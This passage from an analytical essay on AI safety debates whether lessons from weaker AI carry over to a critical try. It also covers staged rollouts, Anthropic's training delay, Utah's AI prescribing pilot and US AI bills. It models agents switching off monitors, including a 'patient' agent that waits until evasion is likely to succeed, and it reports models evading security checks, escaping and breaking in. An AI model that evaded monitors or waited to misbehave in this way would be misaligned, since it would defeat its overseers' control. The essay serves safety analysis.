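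Every mechanism for undoing errors has this weakness, because it can't undo an error that damages the mechanism itself. A company that lets an AI agent maintain its computers could lose its off switch in the same way, even if the agent isn't malicious. A second receiver that no update could alter might have saved Viking 1, and a company can keep a way to cut the power that doesn't depend on any software the AI can change. Yudkowsky would probably approve of such a safeguard, but he would still regard the lander as out of reach. He compares such mechanisms to an airplane's wings, which hold the plane up without making it weightless.

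Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) argues that even if people can't solve alignment, they can catch and fix misalignment in early AGI. It says they should make it a top priority to build and test safeguards that let them correct course after building or deploying a misaligned model. However, a company has to test these safeguards on models weaker than the one it is worried about, so the results may not carry over.

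### One attempt made of many

Yudkowsky calls it a fallacy of composition to conclude that people will recover from the next AI failure because they have recovered from many others. A shoe company's founders can redesign the shoe as often as they like, but they lose the company if the money runs out. In 1940 France could fight on after losing many soldiers, but not after the German breakthrough in the Ardennes. It had spent the previous decade building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts based on lessons from the First World War.

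Some commenters object that historians think the Maginot Line worked, since France built it to push a German attack toward Belgium. Yudkowsky replies that the French high command disregarded war games that had shown the danger in the Ardennes. This makes France a worse example for his argument than the Mars Observer, because if the war games did reveal the danger, the right lesson was available from a safe experiment and the generals ignored it.

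Christiano (2022) is more optimistic about building large projects from small parts. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he expects early powerful AI to learn on small tasks with quick feedback, and people to combine those abilities in large collaborative projects. Suppose a project consists of 1,000 small tasks, and tests show that an AI gets each one right 99.99% of the time. If the errors are independent, all 1,000 tasks go right about 90% of the time. But this assumes that parts that work separately also work together, which isn't always true. The Mars Observer's valve, for example, was dangerous only in combination with a long flight and an engine restart.

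Yudkowsky's most persuasive comparison is to lending money. Lending a man ten dollars doesn't show whether he can be trusted with a billion, since he may repay it because he is honest or because ten dollars isn't worth stealing. He could steal the billion without having changed, because the larger sum gives him a reason to steal that the smaller one didn't. Similarly, a weak AI that reasons correctly knows it could not win a fight with humanity, and it may behave well only for that reason.

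In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky says that ordinary science could overcome the difficulties he lists if it had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He worries about having to rely on early ideas. For example, most neural networks for decades used sigmoids, functions that squeeze any number into the range from 0 to 1. A sigmoid passes back at most a quarter of the signal a network learns from, so ten layers of them can weaken the signal a millionfold (leaving aside the strength of the connections between layers). The function that later replaced it keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, and it works much better. Researchers could safely take decades to find it because a network that learns badly doesn't kill anyone.

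### Learning something and learning enough

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but objects that Yudkowsky often goes from this to claiming that people can't learn anything about alignment beforehand. Researchers can already build small models of alignment failures, for example, and work toward standards for understanding a model's internals that they can't yet meet. They can also study whether an AI changes its behavior to deceive its trainers, well before any AI can do so successfully.

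Christiano also argues that people can keep training an AI system as its intelligence gradually increases. He sees no likely way of building AI that would require them to train a weak system and then rely on the same training in a vastly stronger one. He compares this to animal breeding. If careful breeders selected humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he expects the method would work throughout the present human range and break down only far beyond it.

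He concedes, however, that a company's failures won't force it to solve alignment until too late. People usually solve technical problems by failing and fixing the failures, but a company can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment. He thinks people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the most general questions. He expects this to make the problem vastly harder for institutions but not so much harder for science.

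In 2026 Yudkowsky denied ever having said that people should learn nothing from earlier AI. Commenters defending him compared the misunderstanding to a conversation in which Alice asks whether she will sell enough paintings to pay her rent, and Bob replies that selling paintings brings in money, which doesn't answer her question.

Both sides accept that experience with weaker systems helps but guarantees nothing. This still leaves room for disagreement. Suppose, for example, that the critical try would fail 90% of the time without any lessons from weaker systems, but only 1% of the time if those lessons hold.

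| Chance that the lessons hold | Chance that the critical try fails |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 2% |

In the third row, Christiano would be right that the earlier work was enormously valuable, since it prevented most of the risk. Yudkowsky would also be right that a one-in-ten chance of losing everything is far too high. They disagree about which row describes the real situation, and they can't settle that by debating the meaning of "critical" or what happened to a Mars probe.

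Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, thinks there is some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of AI capability, and that preparing with weaker AI can substantially change that chance. How much it helps depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time, and how closely those systems resemble the stronger ones. Marks says the essay doesn't change his mind, because it makes clear that people can prepare for a critical try but doesn't settle how much that preparation helps. Past space missions include both failures, such as Mars Observer, and successes, such as the moon landings.

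In another comment, Jackson Wagner, a former aerospace engineer, gives rough failure rates for CubeSats, small satellites that often come from universities. Up to about 2009, roughly half never made contact after launch or went silent within days. The share later fell to around 20%. Wagner mostly credits companies that launched many copies of a design they had worked hard on, and the growing supply of ready-made parts that had already flown. For teams that start from scratch without much preparation, he guesses that the failure rate may still be 80%. Even within one field, then, lessons carry over well in some cases and poorly in others, and they seem to carry over best when the new satellite closely resembles the old ones.

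### How much successive systems differ

Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also treats "first" as a matter of degree. The first rocket to reach orbit was a first try in a strong sense. The eleventh flight of an identical capsule with different astronauts hardly counts as one. He thinks the critical AI will be fairly close to the rocket, for reasons that include these:

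- Companies usually change many things between models. They test the changes briefly, combine them, and scale up the result.
- The AI may be able to tell whether it is really running a company's research or is in a test. Engineers can put a dummy in a rocket because the rocket doesn't know the difference.
- An AI that spends months making discoveries and debating with thousands of copies of itself may change its mind about what it wants, and no short test would show this.

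The first difference is common in engineering, and good testing can reduce it. The second is much harder to deal with because it undermines the tests themselves. It is already visible in recent Claude models, which often consider whether they are being tested. The third resembles the slow harms that short trials miss, except that the AI's copies may do years of thinking in a few weeks.

Kokotajlo expects more than one critical try, because each generation of AI may help build the next, and a well-behaved generation could produce a badly behaved one. If each try is independent and has a two-thirds chance of success, the chance that two both succeed is 44%. He puts the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if companies race each other as they now plan to, but says he has no good way to calculate it.

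Kokotajlo's remedies follow from his definition. People can make a try less of a first by running realistic tests in very similar situations and using methods to keep the AI from recognizing the tests. They can make it less critical by adding monitoring and backups, so that a failure is no longer fatal. A staged rollout attempts both, since each stage resembles the next and exposes only some users.

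Many people who expect the lessons to hold rely on AI to extend them. Christiano thinks that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it can also greatly speed up alignment research. People could then do far more preparation before the critical try than they could in the same time without AI. He also says that checking is much easier than generating in almost every field. If so, people could use an AI's safety proposals even if they couldn't have invented them. However, they would still have to try out a superhuman proposal on a weaker system.

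One commenter suggests that the critical try may then be the decision to hand this work to AI. Yudkowsky tells another commenter that a sufficiently advanced AI could easily align its successor, and that even a weaker AI would be enough if it could stabilize the world and notice when it was unable to align the next system. So he thinks the series of critical tries could end, but he doubts that people can reach that point safely.

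### If no single release has to be perfect

Some gradualists go further than Christiano and doubt that there will be any critical try. In their view, people will release one imperfect system after another, see what goes wrong, and fix it in the next version. In early 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Microsoft restricted it within days, and such outbursts did not become common in later chatbots. If AI takes over the world's work gradually, no single release has to be perfect because none can seize control. This view is close to OpenAI's claim that progress is continuous, which Mowshowitz disputes.

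Yudkowsky answers that the German army also entered France one battalion after another. The French could watch it happen, but had no time to rebuild their defenses between the first battalion and the second. Gradual change helps only if people can learn and react faster than the change arrives.

Carlsmith distinguishes four ways in which AI could be in a position to take over, each with its own first critical try. The gradualists would also need to account for these.

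| Who could take over | How hard this is to avoid, according to Carlsmith |
|---|---|
| One AI on its own | Possible to avoid, if people keep the rest of the world strong enough compared with each AI |
| Several AIs working together | Harder, because people will probably need some AIs to keep others in check |
| Many AIs seeking power at about the same time, without working together | Harder still, because cutting off their communication doesn't prevent it |
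| Many AIs seeking power over a long period, without working together | Easier than the previous case, because people have time to correct each attempt |

Gradual progress helps most in the first and last cases. If one AI escapes onto other computers and a second escapes six months later, people may have dealt with the first by then. They may not have if the second escapes only a few days later. Such attempts could come closer together if a war or natural disaster gave many AIs the same opportunity at once, or if AIs saw one of them succeed.

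In the second and third cases, every release may look safe. Suppose a bank, a power company and an army each test their AI thoroughly, and each could switch its own AI off and manage without it for a week. None has tested what happens if all three systems fail in the same week. Vaid's networks of agents have shown on a small scale that testing agents one at a time can miss what they do together. The gradualists' argument therefore makes a takeover by a single AI seem less likely, but it doesn't establish that there will be no critical try.

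Carlsmith concludes that people should try to keep any single AI from ever being able to take over. This would be valuable whether or not lessons from weaker systems carry over, because nobody would have to rely on those lessons to predict what an AI capable of takeover would do.

### Four measurements and a fifth

Good evidence about weaker systems can mislead us about stronger ones. Suppose a company gives its AI agents 10,000 tasks at each of four capability levels and counts how often they do something they were told not to do. The rate halves with each level, and the company wants to predict the rate at the fifth.

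| Capability level | Fault rate with a smooth trend | Fault rate with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 30.5% |

In the middle column, all the faults are careless mistakes, and better agents make fewer of them. The rate at level c is 16% × 2^(−c), which gives 0.5% at level 5. A statistician who fitted this trend and allowed for chance in the counts would put the level 5 rate between about 0.42% and 0.60%.

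In the right-hand column, careless mistakes fall in the same way. But level 5 agents are the first that can switch off their monitoring program, and they do so in 30% of tasks because it slows them down. The statistician's range is now wrong by a factor of about 50. It looked precise because it left out the possibility that the trend would break.

Collecting more data at the first four levels can't show whether such a threshold exists, because both columns predict the same results there. If the company thought at the start that there was a 10% chance of one, it should still think so after a million more tasks at level 4. It should then expect a fault rate at level 5 of 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 30.5%, or 3.5%, seven times what the trend predicts.

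One commenter on the essay makes the same point about nuclear weapons. If people fear that a bomb of a certain size will ignite the atmosphere, testing one a tenth as large and then one a fifth as large doesn't help. The physicists who studied this danger in 1946 relied on calculation instead, but nobody has a comparable theory for calculating what an AI will do.

A different experiment could still reveal the threshold in advance. An agent switches off its monitor only if it is both able and inclined to, and people can test the inclination separately. The company could put a level 3 agent in a sandbox and give its monitor an obvious off switch. If the agent uses the switch in 30% of tasks, the company learns about the problem two levels early. Christiano has this kind of study in mind when he says that people can investigate deception before it becomes dangerous.

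The test has two weaknesses. The agent may recognize the sandbox, and its inclination to tamper with a monitor may depend on its ability. An agent that would leave a monitor alone while it expects to be caught may tamper with it once it expects to go undetected.

Gradualists answer that AI can be released in smaller steps, but whether that works depends on this second weakness. Suppose the company releases four extra versions between level 4 and level 5, and each version is more likely than the last to succeed if it tries to switch off the monitor. The company runs 1,000 trials of each version. A careless agent tries in 30% of trials, whatever its chances of success. A patient agent never tries until its chances are better than even, and from then on it also tries in 30% of trials.

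| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Careless agent: caught / succeeded | Patient agent: caught / succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 297 / 3 | 0 / 0 |
| 5% | 285 / 15 | 0 / 0 |
| 20% | 240 / 60 | 0 / 0 |
| 60% | 120 / 180 | 120 / 180 |

The company will almost certainly catch several attempts by a careless agent before one succeeds, and it can stop there. If the agent is patient, three versions in a row will look perfectly safe, and the first attempt will probably succeed. Adding more steps would help only if some version overestimated its chances and tried too early.

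The failures people have seen so far mostly look careless. OpenAI's long-running model, for example, announced that it was getting round a security check. This is somewhat encouraging, but it doesn't rule out patient models, because those wouldn't have produced any visible failures. Christiano argues that training rewards impressive results and so selects against AIs that hide what they can do. If he is right, people will at least know roughly when a model becomes able to defeat its monitor. They still won't know whether it will do so, because an AI can show its abilities while hiding its intentions.

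### From one model generation to the next

Researchers could test transfer most directly by applying a fix that worked on one generation of models, unchanged, to the next generation and measuring the result with new tests. One commenter on the essay says it would matter a great deal to him if safety researchers at the leading companies found that they learn a lot from model to model. He thinks the burden of proof is on those who expect one future step to differ from all the earlier ones, because forecasters can usually learn something from similar cases.

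OpenAI's experience in July 2026 was a partial test, with an unfavorable result. Safeguards that had seemed adequate for earlier models failed against the long-running model because it kept trying where the earlier models had given up. In most products, that persistence would be an improvement. The repaired safeguards then held for several weeks with the same model, but only a trial with an even more persistent successor can show whether they carry over.

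Tests can also fail to carry over. Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score on Anthropic's misalignment tests, for example, may have meant only that the model recognized them as tests. When a score means different things for an old model and a new one, comparing the two gives a false trend, as in the fault-rate example. A company that wants to measure transfer therefore needs some tests that the new model cannot recognize, or a tool that shows whether the model has recognized them.

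A long record would be better than a few cases. Suppose a company tracks 20 fixes from one generation to the next and all of them hold. Up to 14% of such fixes could still fail (the exact 95% upper bound). The record would be encouraging evidence about ordinary upgrades, but much weaker evidence about the first system that people couldn't switch off, because all 20 fixes would come from systems that they could.

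Bad results would be more informative. If a third of the fixes failed between consecutive generations of models that differ only modestly, people would have little reason to trust the remaining fixes to work after a larger change, and Yudkowsky's fourth premise would look much stronger. In either case, a company could improve the evidence by publishing its prediction for each fault before it trains the next model. If its predictions kept failing even for models it could safely switch off, it would have a strong reason to stop before building a model without that safeguard.

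## Slowing outputs to the speed of trials

People who can't speed up their trials can still keep pace by using fewer outputs. If an AI proposes 400 outputs a week and a company can try only 40, the company can turn down the other 360. Similarly, an AI company can finish testing one model before it builds the next. Organizations may hold back without meaning to, because they are slow to change. AI companies may choose to hold back, or governments may make them.

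### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that slow adoption will give people plenty of time. Researchers can invent a method quickly, but organizations take much longer to change how they work. Factory owners needed decades to get much out of electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories. Where mistakes can kill people, safety rules and bad experiences slow adoption further. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

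If adoption is slow, most AI outputs will in effect go through a staged rollout that nobody had to organize. But this works as a trial only if someone watches for harm. Leaded gasoline spread for decades, and the slow pace didn't reveal its harm to children. Slow adoption also delays good outputs as much as bad ones.

Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project disagree. They wrote *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman within a few years. In a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, they point out that many people use chatbots at work without waiting for their employers to adapt. More importantly, the dangerous part of their scenario happens inside an AI company that uses its strongest model to build the next one. The company can use each new model the day it finishes training, without having to persuade customers, so it wouldn't slow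 down even if hospitals took thirty years to adopt AI.

Recent reporting supports them on this point. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen sources, who say both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely, and some want to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An unreleased model was also behind the break-in at Hugging Face, so a company was harmed by an AI that no customer had adopted. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

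Internal use also leaves fewer people to notice a fault. A fault that affects one user in 100,000 has only about a 5% chance of affecting any of 5,000 employees, but it would affect about 1,000 of 100 million customers.

In a joint article in late 2025, the two camps agreed that a secret burst of AI progress inside a company would be bad and that governments should watch for one. Slow adoption can protect people from a new drug or power grid design because somebody has to agree to use it. But it gives little protection when the maker is the only user, or when an output reaches people who never chose it.

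### Anthropic's delay

An AI company can instead slow itself down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. His sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejects a full stop as "infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he thinks people can build it safely.

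By the end of November, Anthropic had taken three steps of its own.

- It delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and to secure its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need in order to copy it.
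- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. It also limited employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring, as Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports.
- It adopted an experimental waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable.

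Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

The estimate is so small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks, so the delayed training run can start with better methods. Both descriptions can be right, since a company that ships a product six weeks late may lose a lot of business to a rival even if the date at which AI becomes dangerous hardly moves.

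How Anthropic uses the delay may matter more than the delay itself. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. The company also said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. This is closer to trial and revert than a fixed delay would be, because the length of the delay depends on results.

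But Anthropic decides for itself whether the result is good enough. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asks whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Outsiders can't easily tell, though evaluators from METR and other organizations may be able to, because Anthropic has given them roughly the same access as employees.

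The waiting period is the more interesting measure because its effect grows as AI progress accelerates. Suppose a company takes 90 days to build each model and needs that model to build the next. A 14-day wait stretches the cycle to 104 days, which slows progress by 13%. If AI later cuts the building time to 14 days, the same wait halves the pace. The real effect would be smaller because researchers can keep working with the older model while they wait.

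Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland's estimates assume that a company applies the wait the whole time AI is taking over AI research.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

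These are medians with wide uncertainty. They come to roughly one waiting period for the first milestone and two for the second, so the wait doesn't add much more time than its own length. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer period.

Two weeks of monitoring would still catch some failures. For example, OpenAI's long-running model got around the restrictions on its outside access in an hour. Monitoring for two weeks would be less effective against a model that waits before misbehaving or harm that develops slowly.

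### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A government can also require an AI's outputs to do well in a limited trial before they are used more widely. In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which Nolla Health's AI prescribes topical acne treatments. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, describes how the company's app examines photographs of a patient's face, asks about medical history and calculates how severe the acne is. The app refers severe or complex cases to a human doctor.

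| Prescriptions | What doctors do |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Take part before the AI issues a prescription |
| Up to 500 | Review each prescription afterward |
| After 500 | Review a sample |

If 100 prescriptions include no serious mistakes, the rule of three puts the highest plausible rate of such mistakes at 3%. With 500 prescriptions, it falls to 0.6%. Such a risk seems reasonable for acne cream, since most mistakes would do little harm and a patient can stop using the cream. For a heart drug, a 0.6% chance of a serious mistake would be far too high.

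The thresholds are set in prescriptions rather than days. A doctor can see at once that the AI chose the wrong cream, but a bad skin reaction may take weeks to appear. If the app reaches its 500th prescription within a week, Utah could loosen the review before most reactions have shown up. A minimum time at each stage would fix this. Reviewing only a sample also makes rare mistakes harder to find, since doctors who check one prescription in 20 will see about one in 20 of the mistakes.

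Some experts don't necessarily oppose AI prescribing, but they want a higher standard for it, with tests comparable to the ones human doctors must pass. Sunil quotes one of them, Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, who said that Utah, in an earlier pilot for prescription renewals, had in effect given a medical license to something that isn't human. The tests would come before the first patient, so they would add to Utah's stages without replacing them.

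### Bills in Congress

The United States has no comparable law for frontier AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious federal proposals as of December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | How it would slow AI companies |
|---|---|
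| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations would evaluate models, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | A company would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal or external use, and the government could limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act fits the problem best, because it covers use inside the companies. A coalition of advocacy groups had asked the Senate for this in September, in a letter published by one of the signatories, ARI (2026). The coalition wrote that recent escapes by AI models show the need for more examination before both internal and external deployment. Approval before public release, as in the MONITOR Act, would not by itself have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released the models involved.

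The draft's main weakness is its timetable. The government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. In that time, a company could complete six consecutive 90-day waiting periods. Congress would also have to pass the draft first. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

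Developers already face some pressure without new legislation. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach, and that the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could already, with almost no preparation, require companies to slow down.

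Critics doubt that the companies' voluntary measures can do the same job. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison between outside evaluators and bank regulators, because regulators can impose serious penalties while an evaluator invited in by a company can only report what it finds. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged a draft bill that Anthropic circulated among lawmakers much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act. Amodei's November proposals go further, since they would let the government block both releases and internal training.

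### How large and how long a trial should be

Utah's 100 and 500 are round numbers, and so are Anthropic's 14 days. The earlier arithmetic on rare harms can be extended to show what such numbers should depend on. It needs three quantities:

- H is the number of people the owner is prepared to see lastingly harmed at any one stage. It should be small when each harm is severe, and it can be larger when the output does a lot of good.
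- q, as before, is the share of harms that people recognize.
- u is the share of harms that remain after the owner withdraws the output.

Before the first stage, nobody knows anything about the output, so the owner should allow for the possibility that it harms everyone who uses it. The first stage should then have no more than

H / u

users. If a stage with n users shows no harm, the highest plausible rate of harm is 3/(qn). At that rate, a next stage with N users would lastingly harm u × N × 3/(qn) people. Keeping this number at or below H gives the largest safe expansion:

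N / n = qH / (3u)

Each stage can be ten times as large as the last, as in the earlier example of a staged rollout, if people recognize every harm but cannot undo any, and the owner accepts 30 cases of harm.

A stage has to last long enough for a harm to appear and for people to trace it and decide what to do, but it has to end before the output becomes entrenched. If no length meets both conditions, the owner has to delay the entrenchment, for example by keeping the system that the output replaces.

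Three examples show how much the answer varies. All the inputs are illustrative guesses, and the AI column covers only harms that affect users one at a time, such as bad medical advice.

| | Web-page change | New drug | Successor AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a harm to appear and for people to respond | 1 hour | 1 year | 6 months |
| Harms that someone recognizes (q) | 90% | 50% | 10% |
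| Harms that withdrawal can't undo (u) | 1% | 100% | 50% |
| Lasting harms accepted at each stage (H) | 100 lost orders | 30 injuries | 300 serious harms |
| Users in the first stage | 10,000 | 30 | 600 |
| Growth from one stage to the next | ×3,000 | ×5 | ×20 |
| Time before full use | 1 hour (30 million visitors) | 7 years (1 million patients) | 2.5 years (1.2 billion users) |

For the web page, one short trial is enough. The owner could even skip it without much risk, but an hour costs almost nothing.

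For the drug, the rule gives stages of 30, 150, 750 and 3,750 people, close to the sizes of the FDA's trial phases. The FDA then departs from the rule by expanding from about 3,000 patients to everyone who needs the drug. If half of all harms go unrecognized, a trial of that size that finds no harm still can't rule out 2,000 injuries among a million patients. Regulators can reasonably accept this risk when the disease is worse, which amounts to choosing a larger H. They also keep monitoring the drug afterward.

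How long the AI model's rollout takes depends heavily on the share of harms people recognize. If they recognized only 1% instead of 10%, each stage could only double the number of users, and reaching everyone would take more than ten years. Better tools for noticing harm would therefore save far more time than faster decisions. If the harms appeared within two weeks, the whole rollout would take ten weeks.

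AI companies wait far less than two and a half years. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 in less than six months, so it replaced the first model before a single stage of this trial would have finished. A company moving this fast is relying on lessons from one model to hold for the next, even for harms it hasn't had time to see.

If nobody could recover from a harm, H is zero, so the rule allows no users until the company has shown in some other way that the model can't cause such a harm with the access it will have.

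The number of users is also a misleading measure of potential damage. A model that 50 researchers use to write the code for its successor could do more damage than one that a million customers use for recipes. Anthropic's 14-day wait addresses this by restricting one dangerous kind of use instead of the number of users. Whether 14 days is enough depends on what Anthropic can observe in that time, and nobody outside the company has a good estimate of q for its models.

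### Limiting inputs or judging results

People disagree about how governments should slow AI because q is hard to estimate. According to Johnson, Amodei is open to governments capping the computing power that companies use for AI research, or blocking new models until their safeguards have improved enough. He is more enthusiastic about blocking models, because it rewards companies for making their technology safer.

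Lifland prefers the cap. He supports giving the government power to block models, but he expects its judgments to be disputed because the science of assessing AI risk is so immature. To enforce a cap, a regulator has to measure computing power, which is hard, but doesn't have to decide whether a model passed a test because it is safe or because it recognized the test.

Lifland's method suits the present better. Blocking unsafe models is more efficient if trials are informative, since it lets safe models through. But if an unsafe model passes 95% of the time, as in the earlier example of a model that detects its test, blocking stops few of them. A cap slows every model, including the safe ones, but it gives people time to develop better tests. It would also lower the generation rate directly, which no test does. The SAFE AI Act would allow both approaches, because it mentions limits on the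 growth of capabilities and on the inputs to development.

### Delayed benefits and impatient rivals

Any slowdown delays good outputs along with bad ones. Amodei writes in his September essay that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If a new drug would save 10,000 lives a year, 5,000 people would die during another six months of trials whom the drug would have saved. The extra trial is worth it if it has a 10% chance of revealing a fault that would have killed 60,000 people, but not if the fault would have killed 20,000. People lose much less by waiting for a web-page change or a slightly better chatbot.

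Rivals who don't wait are a harder problem. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, repeats Anthropic's remark that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, gives an example. Suppose Anthropic believes that things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. Anthropic would then expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely.

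Slowing down is different from stopping, because a company that slows down may still finish first. Suppose that care would raise Anthropic's own chance of success from 80% to 90%. If r is the chance that a rival overtakes it as a result, the overall chance of success is

0.9(1 − r) + 0.6r = 0.9 − 0.3r

This is better than 80% as long as r is below one third. A six-week delay probably keeps r below that, and a delay of several years almost certainly doesn't. The argument also depends on Anthropic's belief that it is safer than its rivals, which the rivals presumably don't share. If every company believes this about itself, they will all hurry. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes the related complaint that Anthropic hopes its example will pull other companies toward better safety practices, but by staying in front it also pulls them toward superintelligence.

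A slowdown that applies to everyone removes most of this problem, which is the best argument for a law. But an American law wouldn't bind foreign rivals. In the passage StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The delay of two and a half years in the AI example is more than twice as long as that lead.

Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, and so would probably require an agreement with China. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an international halt led by the United States and China, with extensive verification because neither would trust the other. Amodei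 puts less weight on international agreement. If he is wrong about how soon people can learn to build AI safely, his plan will not allow enough time.

Waiting also doesn't reveal harms that appear only with wide use, such as employers distrusting everyone's school grades because of AI tutors. Gans's argument for faster adoption is somewhat persuasive here, provided that people can still reverse the adoption. Schools could move on to the next stage without waiting longer, but they should keep enough teachers and old exams to go back.
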